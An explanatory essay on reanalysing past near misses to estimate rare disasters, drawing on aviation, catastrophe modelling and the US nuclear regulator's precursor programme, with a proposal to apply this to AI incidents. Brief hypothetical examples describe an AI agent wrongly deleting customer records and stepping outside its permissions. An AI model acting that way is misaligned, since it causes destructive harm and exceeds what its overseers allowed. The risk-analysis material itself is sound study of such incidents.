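# Reanalysing past AI failures as near misses to estimate worse outcomes

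## Why a harmless outcome can hide a serious risk

Downward counterfactual analysis uses events that ended mildly to learn about rare disasters. An analyst takes a real event, asks how it could have ended worse and, where the evidence allows, estimates how likely that worse ending was. Catastrophe modellers have tried it on earthquakes and terrorist attacks, and nuclear regulators apply a related method to reactor faults.

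On July 7, 2017, controllers at San Francisco International Airport cleared an Air Canada Airbus A320 to land on Runway 28R, but the crew lined up with a parallel taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident* (2018) reports that the A320 flew over the first two airliners and descended to about 60 feet before it began to climb. The incident injured nobody and damaged no aircraft, but Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, said it "could very easily have had a catastrophic outcome".

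The A320's landing approach adds nothing to a table of aviation deaths or insurance losses, but it could have ended in a serious accident. *Reimagining history* (2017), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling company RMS, put the plane five seconds from hitting the third aircraft in the queue, in an accident that would have involved more than 500 passengers. Those figures rest on press coverage from before the investigation ended. The report also gave the margin as 30 metres, whereas the investigators put it at 60 feet, or about 18 metres. How close an event came to disaster is itself an estimate, and it can change considerably as more facts emerge.

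Analysts might be able to estimate the risk of AI disasters that have not happened by reanalysing past incidents as near misses. This approach is appealing because AI is a young technology with few disasters to count but many smaller failures, some of which researchers and volunteers already collect in public databases.

### The basic terms

An AI *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or came close to doing so. If a software agent wrongly deletes 40 customer records, that is an incident, and it would still be one if a human reviewer had caught the command before it ran. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, or that caused far less than it could have. If the agent had access to four million records, the deletion was also a near miss, even though it did some damage.

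A *downward counterfactual* is a version of a past event that ends worse than the real one. For example, the agent deletes all four million records, or the A320 pulls up five seconds later. An *upward counterfactual* ends better, such as when the agent deletes nothing, or the crew takes proper note before the flight that the neighbouring runway is closed and lands on the correct one. The terms come from psychology, and Lloyd's cites psychologists' finding that people think of upward counterfactuals much more often than downward ones. People ask how they could have prevented a disaster, but they seldom ask questions after a lucky escape.

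*Exposure* is the amount of use over which someone counts incidents, measured in units such as reactor-years, miles driven or agent-hours. Three incidents in one million agent-hours is a rate 100 times as high as three in 100 million.

An *exceedance curve* gives, for each level of loss, the yearly probability that losses reach or exceed it. The *return period* of a loss is the average time between losses at least that large, which is one divided by the yearly probability. The table shows four points from an invented curve.

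| Loss of at least | Yearly probability | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 2 years |
| $10 million | 10% | 10 years |
| $100 million | 2% | 50 years |
| $1 billion | 0.4% | 250 years |

*Tail risk* is the risk from rare and very severe outcomes, here the bottom row. It can matter more than you would expect from its probability. If there is at most one loss a year and every loss is counted at the lowest value in its band, the average yearly loss is $6.8 million, of which billion-dollar losses contribute $4 million.

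### What a clean record can rule out

On that same invented curve, the chance of getting through 50 years without a billion-dollar loss is 0.996 to the power of 50, or about 82%. So 50 years of perfect records would most likely contain no example of the events that make up most of the average loss. Lloyd's warns insurers that, for rare events, an absence of losses can give a false picture of the threat, because near misses and good luck have shaped the record.

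Natural hazards provide real examples. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Tohoku, Japan, in March 2011 led to about 20,000 deaths, and no hazard model for the region had allowed for one so large. As Woo recounts in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), modellers had been very confident that the maximum magnitude was 8.2. An earthquake in the year 869 might have corrected them, but its size was still in doubt.

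Statisticians have a simple way to say how much a clean record does establish. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster in one period, say a year, and suppose that *n* periods have passed without one. If the periods are independent and *p* stays the same throughout, the probability of such a record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

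After 50 years without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is about 3/50, or 6% (5.8% by the exact calculation), which corresponds to roughly one disaster every 17 years. The record is therefore compatible with a disaster every 17 years, one every 250 years, or no hazard at all. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand per year would take about 3,000 years without a disaster.

For a technology with a short history, the result is close to useless. Three years without a disaster are too few for the approximation, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the yearly risk. Counting tasks instead of years can give a much lower bound, but one that still allows many disasters if use grows. If AI agents had completed ten million tasks without a disaster, the bound would be three disasters per ten million tasks. If use then grew to a billion tasks a year, the same bound would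 allow 300 disasters a year. The calculation also assumes that the risk per task stays constant and that tasks fail independently. Both assumptions are doubtful for systems that developers replace every few months and run in many identical copies.

The true rate may be far below the upper bound of 3/*n*, and people who quote that bound as the risk itself overstate the danger. But when no disasters have occurred, counting them leaves a very wide range of possible rates. Near misses offer a second source of evidence about the same hazard, but people tend to misread them.

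### How people judge an event that ended well

*Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome adds no information about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students written medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated his physician's decision to operate on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had faced the same odds both times.

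Each student saw both versions, spaced well apart. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. It was still 0.64 among participants who said outcomes should not count in such a judgment.

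Judging a decision by its outcome is misleading after a near miss, because the outcome was good partly because of luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to mission success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed. In further studies, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not.

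These people had some reason to be reassured, since a system that survives a scare may be sturdier than anyone knew. Baron and Hershey allow that people can learn from outcomes. For example, drawing cards from a deck gives you information about its make-up only if you don't already know it. But a single escape supports very little confidence. With one success in one trial, the formula above excludes only failure probabilities over 95%. The same event also shows that the danger does arise in practice, which may well be more important. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether updating on the good outcome explained their participants' reactions and found that it did not fit well. The participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

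Not every near miss has this effect. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which look like successes, from "vulnerable" ones, which look like disasters that almost happened. Residents may take a hurricane that turns away and leaves their town untouched as evidence that the town is safe. If the hurricane drops a tree on an empty car, they are more likely to think about who might have been sitting inside. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports an experiment on hurricane threats. Participants who heard about an earlier near miss without damage were less likely to take protective measures than those who heard about one with visible bad effects or about no near miss at all.

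Expertise seems to offer only limited protection against misreading near misses. The NASA staff in the 2008 study gave much the same ratings to lucky and successful managers. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a press release about a later study by the same researchers with Matthew Cronin, reports that specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters also chose less flood insurance after a near miss. Safety professionals may be an exception in their own line of work. The American Industrial Hygiene Association's article *Interpreting near misses* describes them as nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before an accident happens.

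Some evidence conflicts with this. Dillon describes a field study of two hurricanes in 1996, in which Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect among South Carolina residents after the first storm had missed them. They found none, and the needless evacuations had only a minor influence on what people did when the second storm came. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses changed the supply of and demand for insurance when traders had to guess what others would do, but did not change individuals' own evaluations. The effect appears in several experiments, but how far it extends to decisions with real stakes is less certain.

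When an agent steps outside its permissions but finishes the job and breaks nothing, the people in charge may record this resilient near miss as a success or not record it at all. That is a practical concern for anyone who collects AI incidents. The opposite concern is that a vivid account of what might have happened can make almost any event feel like a narrow escape, without changing the probability that it would have ended badly.

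### Imagining, ranking and estimating

People who reanalyse near misses want different things from them, and discussions often run these together.

The least demanding aim is to imagine scenarios that everyone has overlooked. The San Francisco approach makes a collision between several loaded airliners easy to picture, and an insurer can estimate the cost of such a collision without knowing how likely it is. Gordon Woo's method, in which analysts imagine a historical event getting worse step by step, serves mainly this purpose. The scenario only has to be plausible. If a workshop comes up with a frightening one, planners should think about it, but the workshop has not shown that it is probable.

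Another aim is to rank incidents by how close they came to disaster, so that investigators know where to spend their time. This requires a common measure, and the choice of measure may change the order. The Flight Safety Foundation also lists a business jet that lined up with an occupied taxiway at Philadelphia and flew over four airliners during its go-around. Philadelphia was the worse of the two events by number of aircraft overflown, but the order might be reversed by height or seconds to impact. Even a good ranking gives only an order, so the top incident might have had one chance in three of ending in disaster, or one in 3,000.

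Estimating a rate requires much more than imagining scenarios does. The analyst needs a *conditional severity probability* for each near miss, which is the probability that it would have reached a stated level of harm, given what is known to have happened. The US nuclear regulator's precursor programme calculates this kind of probability for reactor events. The analyst also needs a reasonably complete count of near misses, including the dull ones, and a measure of exposure to divide by. A collection of the most alarming stories can be very useful for imagining scenarios and still be worthless for estimating a rate.

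Suppose that AI agents run for five million hours with no disaster and ten near misses, and that each near miss had one chance in 50 of becoming a disaster. That gives 10 × 1/50 = 0.2 expected disasters, or one per 25 million hours. The clean record alone gives an upper bound of three per five million hours, which is 15 times higher, so here the near misses make the risk look lower. If the log contained only half of the near misses, the estimate would double. If each near miss instead had one chance in five of becoming a disaster, the original estimate would rise tenfold, to one disaster per 2.5 million hours, and ten harmless endings would still be unsurprising, with a probability of about 11%. One chance in two would be much harder to believe, since ten such events would all end harmlessly only about once in a thousand tries.

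## How catastrophe modellers rerun historical events

The calculation with ten near misses assumed that each had a one-in-50 chance of becoming a disaster. Catastrophe modellers have tried to estimate that kind of probability for real storms, fires and terrorist plots. They start with the kind of model that insurers already use to set prices.

A standard catastrophe model works forwards from hazard to loss. For hurricanes, the modeller simulates thousands of years of storms, each with its own track and wind speed. The model estimates the damage to each building from the wind there, using vulnerability functions, which are formulas based on engineering studies and past losses. It then applies the policy terms to find the insured loss. If 40 out of 10,000 simulated years contain a loss of at least $1 billion, the yearly probability of such a loss is 0.4%. Repeating the count for other loss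 amounts gives the exceedance curve.

The curve reflects only the storms in the simulation. Lloyd's notes that models have to finish running within a few hours, which limits how many events they can include. Rival models can also have the same gaps, because their makers calibrate them against the same short history.

An experiment in the Lloyd's report shows that a short history gives only a rough estimate of risk. The experimenter assumes that a hurricane model is exactly right and uses it to generate 1,000 alternative versions of the past 110 years. In 95% of these histories, the average yearly loss falls between 69% and 142% of the true value. The number of Category 5 hurricanes that reach land averages 4.4, but anything from one to ten would be unsurprising. An insurer who had seen one such storm would estimate a much lower risk than an insurer who had seen nine, even though both faced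 the same hazard.

From about 2016, Gordon Woo of RMS applied this idea to single events. Woo takes a real storm or fire and changes a few of its circumstances, instead of using a model to resimulate a whole century.

### Moving an event into the dangerous region

Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, describes the state of a hazard as a function of *n* variables:

*S* = *f*[*X*(1), *X*(2), …, *X*(*n*)]

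For a wildfire near a city, *X*(1) could be the number of new ignitions, *X*(2) the strength and direction of the wind, and *X*(3) the capacity of the fire crews. Every combination of values is a point in a space with *n* dimensions. Losses begin when the system enters a dangerous region of that space, which Woo calls *D*(*t*) because it can change over time. A near miss is a point just outside this region. A *perturbation* is a specified change to one or more circumstances of a past event, made to see how the outcome changes. A small perturbation may be enough to move a near miss into the dangerous region. It can also move an event that already did damage into a much worse part of the region.

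When the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* was wrecked, the outcome depended mostly on one variable, *X*(1), the ship's distance from the safety contour around the Italian island of Giglio. On the official route, this distance was more than 10 kilometres, so even a gross navigational error would have been harmless. But the ship had a tradition of sailing close to the island to please passengers and islanders, which reduced the distance to about zero. On January 13, 2012, a navigational error at that distance wrecked the ship and cost insurers over $2 billion. The earlier sail-pasts were near misses, but no loss record included them.

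For each past event, Woo asks which changes would have moved it towards disaster and how likely each change was. For event *j*, this gives a table of losses *C*₁(*j*), *C*₂(*j*), *C*₃(*j*) and so on, with probabilities *p*₁(*j*), *p*₂(*j*), *p*₃(*j*). The tables for all recorded events are the building blocks of a basic catastrophe model.

An insurer can also start from an extreme loss, perhaps one that would bankrupt it, and look for historical events that could have caused a loss of that size if something had gone differently. This is called *reverse stress testing*.

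### Three probabilities and their origins

A fire broke out in the East Bay Hills of California on October 19, 1991, and by nightfall crews were bringing it under control. The next morning a new ignition spread on the hot, dry Diablo wind and overwhelmed them. The fire destroyed more than 3,800 homes and killed 25 people, and crews contained it only when the wind changed. Woo puts the chance that the wind would have lasted another half-day at "a few percent", and says that such an estimate can be made from decades of Californian weather records. An analyst would find similar winds that had already blown for as long and count how many lasted another 12 hours. Anyone with the same records could check the result. Woo gives no figure for the loss if the wind had lasted, saying only that it would have gone far beyond the actual $2.7 billion.

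Rerunning the liquid explosives plot of 2006 requires a different kind of evidence, because no archive records how often such plots succeed. Al Qaeda planned to bring down as many as seven transatlantic aircraft, but the security services stopped the plot. Woo uses a model of how the services find plotters by tracing the contacts of known suspects. The modelled probability of detection rises with the size of the group, from 26% for a lone attacker to 46% for two, 78% for five and 95% for ten. These figures are almost exactly what you would get if each member independently had a 26% chance of giving the plot away. The chance of all ten members escaping notice would then be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%.

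Woo estimates the chance of success at about 8% by combining the chance of escaping detection with the chance that the bombs work, but doesn't state the size of the group or the failure rate. Seven plotters with a two-in-three chance of working bombs would give that answer, but so would other combinations. The 8% is therefore an estimate for plots of a certain size and technical difficulty. Someone who knew how closely the police had been watching this particular group might have given a very different figure.

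Hurricane Irene reached the New York area as a tropical storm in August 2011, and the area narrowly avoided the flooding that Superstorm Sandy brought a year later. According to Woo, there was a 1% probability at one point on Irene's track of an insured loss above $50 billion. Woo gives no source for this figure. It may come from a forecast, like the 25% probability that Woo says forecasters gave at one stage in 2004 of Hurricane Ivan striking New Orleans at extreme strength. Irene is the only one of the three cases with both a probability and a loss, and the only one with no stated evidence for the probability.

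The probability that a storm will hit a city rises and falls along its track, so the analyst has to choose when to measure it. Choosing each storm's most threatening moment overstates the expected number of hits. Suppose that 100 storms each start with a 1% chance of hitting, which makes one expected hit. Four of them later reach 25%, while the chance for the other 96 drops to zero. Adding up each storm's highest probability gives 4 × 25% + 96 × 1%, or 1.96 expected hits, nearly twice the true figure. A fixed rule, such as always using the first forecast, avoids this error.

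### Counting eruptions that failed

Woo's account of the Soufrière Hills volcano, on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, goes further than the other cases because it ends in a yearly rate. The standard catalogue of volcanoes, published in 1994, listed a single eruption there, in 1630. It left out three periods of unrest in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, which Woo suggests were failed attempts at eruption. If *f*(*U*) is the yearly rate of unrest and Pr(*E*|*U*) is the probability that unrest leads to an eruption, then

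Pr(*E*) = *f*(*U*) × Pr(*E*|*U*)

Woo estimates the chance of an eruption at about 1% a year. Counting one eruption in the 365 years up to 1995 would give only 0.27%. The volcano erupted in 1995, and two years later it destroyed the island's capital, Plymouth.

The paper gives no value for Pr(*E*|*U*), but its result of 1% a year implies one. Three periods of unrest in a century make a rate of 3% a year, so about one in three would have to lead to an eruption. This is consistent with the record, since the probability that three periods would all pass without an eruption is (2/3)³, or 30%. However, one in ten fits the record even better, and would lower the estimate to 0.3%, hardly more than the catalogue alone suggests. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from the value of Pr(*E*|*U*), which cannot be determined from the count of near misses.

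To find that number, Woo recommends a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram that links causes to observations with conditional probabilities. The analyst uses it to calculate how probable an eruption was, given the tremors and other signs observed at the time. Volcanologists later built one for the 1976 crisis on Guadeloupe, when the authorities evacuated the area around a volcano but no major eruption followed. Lloyd's reports that the calculated probability was high enough to justify the evacuation on cost-benefit grounds.

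The mathematical appendix of the Lloyd's report extends the Montserrat formula to many kinds of *precursor*, meaning a real event that forms part of a sequence that could lead to a serious accident. Let *f*(*I*ⱼ) be the yearly frequency of precursor type *j*, and let *H*ₖ be a hazard it might turn into. If the precursors are independent, the yearly frequency of losses above a threshold *ℓ* is

Freq(*L* > *ℓ*) = Σⱼ *f*(*I*ⱼ) × Σₖ Pr(*H*ₖ|*I*ⱼ) × Pr(*L* > *ℓ*|*H*ₖ)

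For terrorism, the precursors are plots with different weapons, and the hazards are successful attacks on particular targets. Existing catastrophe models provide the last factor, the loss from a given attack. Estimating the frequencies of plots requires as large a database of them as possible. The middle factor, Pr(*H*ₖ|*I*ⱼ), is the probability that a given plot leads to a given attack. It is hard to estimate and has to come from counterfactual analysis.

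Lloyd's also describes a more practical procedure for hazards that no commercial model covers. Insurers sometimes price such cover from a single past loss. The report tells them instead to:

1. identify the conditions behind the few known losses and near misses, such as heavy rain at high tide;
2. collect data on each condition;
3. build a large catalogue of simulated periods by drawing values for each condition at random;
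4. calculate the loss in every period and apply the policy terms;
5. average the losses to get a price, and check the results against what has actually happened.

This produces an exceedance curve, but the far end of the curve depends on how often bad conditions coincide. An analyst who draws each condition separately will misjudge how often that happens if bad conditions tend to occur together. The appendix uses joint distributions to account for this. In its hurricane example, sea temperature and the El Niño cycle both affect where storms form.

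### Searching for worse versions

Someone has to think of the perturbation before any of these calculations can be done. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* describes a method in which the analyst takes a notable event and looks for a change that would have made the loss about 10% worse, then for changes that would have increased it further, until no plausible ones remain. Woo recommends doing this in a group, with people taking turns around a table. Twenty-eight participants tried it at a workshop in Singapore in August 2019. In one of their worse versions of a 2016 earthquake in Ecuador, the army did not help with the rescue. The decision to involve the army had been controversial at the time.

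Woo suggests changing the time of the event first, then its energy, its location and the human decisions around it. The Gorkha earthquake struck Nepal just before noon on a Saturday in April 2015, when many villagers were outdoors, and killed about 9,000 people. The casualty rate might have been five times higher if it had struck at night. During lessons on a weekday, even one death per wrecked classroom would have meant more than 25,000 deaths. In a later abstract, *Downward counterfactual search for cascading losses*, Woo (2024) looks for tipping points at which one loss sets off others, because such cascades make very large losses more common.

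The search cannot find a disaster unlike anything on record, and the analyst may already know which disaster to look for. Woo reconstructs a path to the September 11 attacks from a 1999 crash in which an EgyptAir pilot deliberately flew into the Atlantic. Woo moves the crash closer to the coast, then into Queens, and finally into a Manhattan skyscraper, but gives no probability for any step, and the path is much easier to find after 2001. The same doubt applies to Woo's claims about Hurricane Katrina and the 2011 Thai floods, and to Woo and Johnson's (2023) suggestion that a similar exercise would have left the world better prepared for COVID-19.

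Lin, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events*, try to make the search more disciplined. Woo is one of the co-authors. Their framework has six steps:

1. Choose a real event and record its consequence.
2. Define which changes are acceptable.
3. Decide when the search will stop, for example when the event breaches a safety standard.
4. Make one acceptable change.
5. Keep the new version if its consequence is worse.
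6. Stop if it meets the criterion from step 3, and otherwise return to step 4.

The second step is the main addition. In the strictest version, no change may make the event less probable, while a looser version lets the probability fall by a stated amount. The paper also lists ten kinds of change to try, including human error, coinciding events and growth in the number of people exposed, but researchers choose which changes to make and in what order.

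The paper's probability rule allows a wide range of outcomes. In one case, the researchers take a small earthquake in southern Malaysia, modelled on shaking that people in Singapore felt in 1922, and move it towards the city in three steps. The ground acceleration in central Singapore rises from 0.125% of gravity to 0.276%, then 3% and finally 10.5%, well past the building standard of 4.5%. They treat every location as equally likely, or at least equally unknown, so the rule allows each move. A damaging earthquake is still less likely than a harmless one, because only a small part of the region is close enough to Singapore. To estimate the probability of shaking above the standard, an analyst would have to work out what share of all the possible locations would produce it.

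### Which results are probabilities

Several other cases do include a number. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* (Gargiulo, Woo and colleagues, 2023) gives one for a version of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident that contaminates Tokyo's water supply much more heavily.

| Event | Worse version | Probability | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm, 2012 | It heads for Earth | 4% | The sun rotates about once in 25 days | Lloyd's |
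| Boston storm surge, 2013 | It arrives at high tide | 1 in 6 | Timing of the tides | Lloyd's |
| Gorkha earthquake, 2015 | It strikes during lessons | 20% | School hours | *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* |
| Singapore hotel collapse, 1986 | It happens at a busier hour | 25% | Restaurant opening hours | Lin and colleagues |
| Ebola epidemic, 2014 | It coincides with a civil war | 50% | Years of war in the previous 25 | Lloyd's |
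| Fukushima accident, 2011 | All reactors are running and the wind blows south | 22.5% | Reactor operation and wind direction | Gargiulo and colleagues |

The top four rows all treat the timing of the event as random. That is reasonable for an earthquake, whose timing has no connection with the school timetable, and it makes these numbers some of the most convincing in the literature. The Ebola figure is much weaker, though it looks similar. Sierra Leone or Liberia had been at war for half of the previous 25 years, but those wars had ended about a decade before the epidemic, so the chance of a war in 2014 was presumably well below 50%.

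The Fukushima figure is the product of two probabilities, 90% and 25%. The 90% may come from the paper's statement that nuclear plants are typically offline about 10% of the time, but that would make it the probability that a single reactor is running. Fukushima had six reactors, and if their outages were independent, all six would be running only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The figure would then fall to about 13%.

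Most of the disaster scenarios that Lloyd's proposes for stress tests have no probability assigned to them. If Hurricane Matthew had hit Palm Beach at Category 4 in 2016, it could have cost US insurers $30 billion, about ten times the actual figure, but the report gives no probability for that. The theft from Bangladesh's central bank the same year presents a similar problem. Hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York payment orders for $951 million, and it paid out $101 million before its systems stopped the rest. One payment was flagged because it was going to a bank on Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker on a sanctions list. The size of the worse loss is known almost to the dollar, but to estimate its probability, an analyst would need to know how often each of the bank's other checks would have failed.

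## How nuclear regulators put a probability on a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has failure rates for the safeguards on nuclear reactors, the kind of data an analyst of the Bangladesh theft would need for the bank's checks. Since 1979, its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has used these rates to calculate how close individual events came to *core damage*, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and may release radioactive material. The programme is the longest-running attempt to put numbers on near misses. The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026.

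In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of accidents at American reactors by combining the failure rates of their parts. Sattison (2004) recounts in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that a committee reviewed the study in 1978 and wanted the NRC to apply the same kind of calculation to real events. The following summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC set up a programme to do this.

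### One valve's path through the programme

On October 5, 2024, a relief valve at Unit 1 of the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, failed to open when operators turned its switch in the control room. Such valves release steam from the cooling system to lower its pressure. The reactor was producing no power at the time, but federal law still required the company to report the failure to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

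Idaho National Laboratory reads these reports for the NRC and drops those that meet none of the programme's criteria. A report stays in if the reactor shut down unexpectedly with complications, if the plant lost its outside electricity supply, or if a safety system could not have done its job. Reviewers can also keep a report if their experience suggests the event could have led to core damage. About 85% of reports are dropped at this stage, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 165 reports for that year, of which 141 were dropped and 24 went to an analyst.

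Some of those 24 needed little work. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled one of two emergency cooling systems while the other was down for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the NRC rated the risk as very low.

The South Texas valve fault required a full analysis. The NRC sent the company a draft on January 24, 2025, and gave it 30 days to respond. The company replied in February with comments about the plant's outside power supply. Plant operators can use the NRC's computer model of their own reactors, so they can rerun the calculation. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) put the added probability of core damage at three in a million, for a fault that the annual report lists as lasting a year.

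The models behind such figures consist of event trees and fault trees. An *event tree* starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each *barrier*, which is anything that can stop the event from getting worse. Each branch has a probability. A *fault tree* gives the probability that one barrier fails. It works back from that failure to the combinations of broken parts, lost power and human mistakes that could cause it.

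### Two measures and their thresholds

If something disturbed the reactor, the analyst calculates the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that core damage would follow, given the disturbance and whatever else had failed. It is the nuclear version of the conditional severity probability.

If equipment was out of order but nothing disturbed the reactor, there is no initiating event to start from. The analyst then calculates the *increase in core damage probability* over the whole time that the equipment was unavailable:

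Increase = Pr(core damage in that time | equipment failed) − Pr(core damage in that time | equipment normal)

A fault that nobody notices for months can therefore score higher than an alarming one that lasts an hour. If a reactor shuts down while equipment is out of order, the analyst calculates both numbers and keeps the larger.

An event generally counts as a precursor if its number is at least one in a million. At one in a thousand it becomes a *significant precursor*, and the NRC reports it to Congress.

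The lower threshold has an exception, so an event can be left out even if it was more dangerous than one that counts. At some plants, a fairly routine loss of normal cooling carries a probability of core damage well above one in a million, and the NRC counts a disturbance there only if it was more dangerous than such a loss. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire. The reactor shut down, and some of its safety equipment had to run on a diesel generator. The NRC put the chance of core damage at six in a million, twice the figure for the stuck valve in Texas. The valve counted as a precursor but the fire did not, because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million.

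### What failed stays failed

To score a near miss, the analyst gives the initiating event a probability of 1, because it happened, and sets everything that failed or was out of service to "failed". Whatever worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing.

If the analyst also held the successes fixed, every event without core damage would score zero, however close it came. Returning the failures to their ordinary rates would give only the plant's everyday risk, whatever happened in the event.

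Suppose that a reactor has two barriers against a loss of outside power. Diesel generators run the cooling pumps, and if they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam cools the fuel until the power returns. In this invented example, the diesels fail in 2 cases out of 1,000 and the steam-driven pump in 2 out of 100. The event tree has three paths:

| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Probability | Result |
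|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | 0.998 | Core safe |
| Fail | Works | 0.002 × 0.98 = 0.00196 | Core safe |
| Fail | Fails | 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.00004 | Core damage |

A loss of power in which the diesels start normally scores 0.00004, or one in 25,000. If the diesels fail and the pump works, the analyst changes the diesels' failure probability from 0.002 to 1, and the score rises to 0.02, or one in 50. The reactor is unharmed both times, but the second event scores 500 times higher.

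Now suppose that the power stays on, but a test shows that the diesels could not have started at any time in the past three months. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, use American data showing about 0.03 losses of outside power per reactor-year, or 0.0075 per three months. Without diesels, the probability of core damage in that time was 0.0075 × 0.02 = 0.00015. With working diesels, it would have been 0.0075 × 0.00004 = 0.0000003. The increase is almost exactly 0.00015, so this fault scores nearly four times as high as a real loss of power in which everything worked.

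The figure of 0.002 for the diesels would come from a fault tree. Suppose there are two diesels, either one is enough, and each fails one time in 50. If they failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But contaminated fuel or a wrong maintenance instruction could stop both. If 8% of diesel failures have a shared cause like these, that adds 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016, four times the probability from independent failures, for a total of 0.002. Ayoub and colleagues let the shared fraction range from 2% to 20%, which in this example would give totals from about 0.0008 to about 0.004.

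Shared causes also complicate the scoring rule. Once one diesel has failed, the chance that the other fails too is 0.002/0.02, or 10%, five times its usual rate. An analyst who kept the second diesel's failure probability at 2% would greatly underestimate the risk of the event.

The rule allows far less invention than Woo's downward search. The analyst assumes that safeguards that held could have failed, but does not usually move the event or make it stronger. There are exceptions, such as the analysis of the St. Lucie plant in Florida. The plant lost its outside power during Hurricane David in September 1979, while the reactor was in cold shutdown, and a diesel generator failed to start. The analysis assumed a 75% probability that this could have happened with the reactor running. The NRC also gives no credit for equipment or recovery actions that were not in place at the time. A plant that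 wants credit for a backup system has to show that it had written procedures and had trained its operators to use it.

### Davis-Besse and the long decline

The most recent event on the NRC's list of significant precursors was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in February 2002. The reactor vessel's head was damaged, and the nozzles that pass through it were cracked. After a serious leak there, the emergency system would have had to pump the escaped water from a sump back into the vessel, but debris might have clogged the sump and the high-pressure pumps might also have failed. The NRC analysed these faults together, although they came to light on different dates, and arrived at a probability of six in a thousand.

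Another NRC programme assesses each failing by a plant's operators separately. That would have worked poorly for Davis-Besse, because all the faulty equipment could have contributed to a single accident. The precursor programme assesses together everything that was out of order at the time, whether or not anyone was to blame.

The list has 57 events. The highest score is 0.4, for a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, which started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks. Forty-one of the events happened before 1980 and four after 1990. The NRC reported that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", a category that includes significant precursors.

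Lesser precursors have become rarer too. The NRC counted 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. The count rose from five in 2023 to ten in 2024, but the rate shows no statistically significant trend over the decade. Diesel generators may be a weak spot. They account for 16 precursors in the past three years, matching the record set in 1990–1992.

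Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Missing those two would have reduced the estimated total to about a third of its actual value. Even with a complete list, adding up precursor probabilities gives a biased estimate of the accident rate.

It is less clear how much of the long decline is real. Sattison argues that the selection criteria and the models changed too much for the programme's reports to show overall risk trends. The NRC does see a significant improvement in safety, but says precursor data should be only one input to that conclusion. It concedes that the simple calculations used until 1992 may have overstated some early scores. If so, the severity of precursors fell less steeply than the scores suggest. The early screening also tended to drop failures that left a working backup, so the counts for the 1970s and 1980s are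 probably too low, and the number of precursors probably fell more steeply than the counts suggest.

### How much detail the answer needs

The programme's first models were crude. They consisted of two sets of event trees, one for each of the two main American reactor designs, and covered only four initiating events. The NRC later sorted the plants into classes, and for the 1994 events it used 75 plant-specific models. But Sattison notes that if a model is too specific to one plant, there is too little operating data to evaluate events with confidence.

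Ayoub and colleagues at ETH Zurich have gone back towards simple models, building one generic model for each of the two designs. If a plant lacks one of the systems in the model, the analyst sets that system to "failed" instead of rebuilding the model. The fault trees stop at whole lines of equipment, such as a pump with its power and cooling supplies, and leave out individual components.

| | ETH model of a pressurised water reactor | Detailed industrial model |
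|---|---|---|
| Event trees | 11 | Hundreds |
| Fault trees | 77 | A few thousand |
| Basic events | 249 | Tens of thousands |

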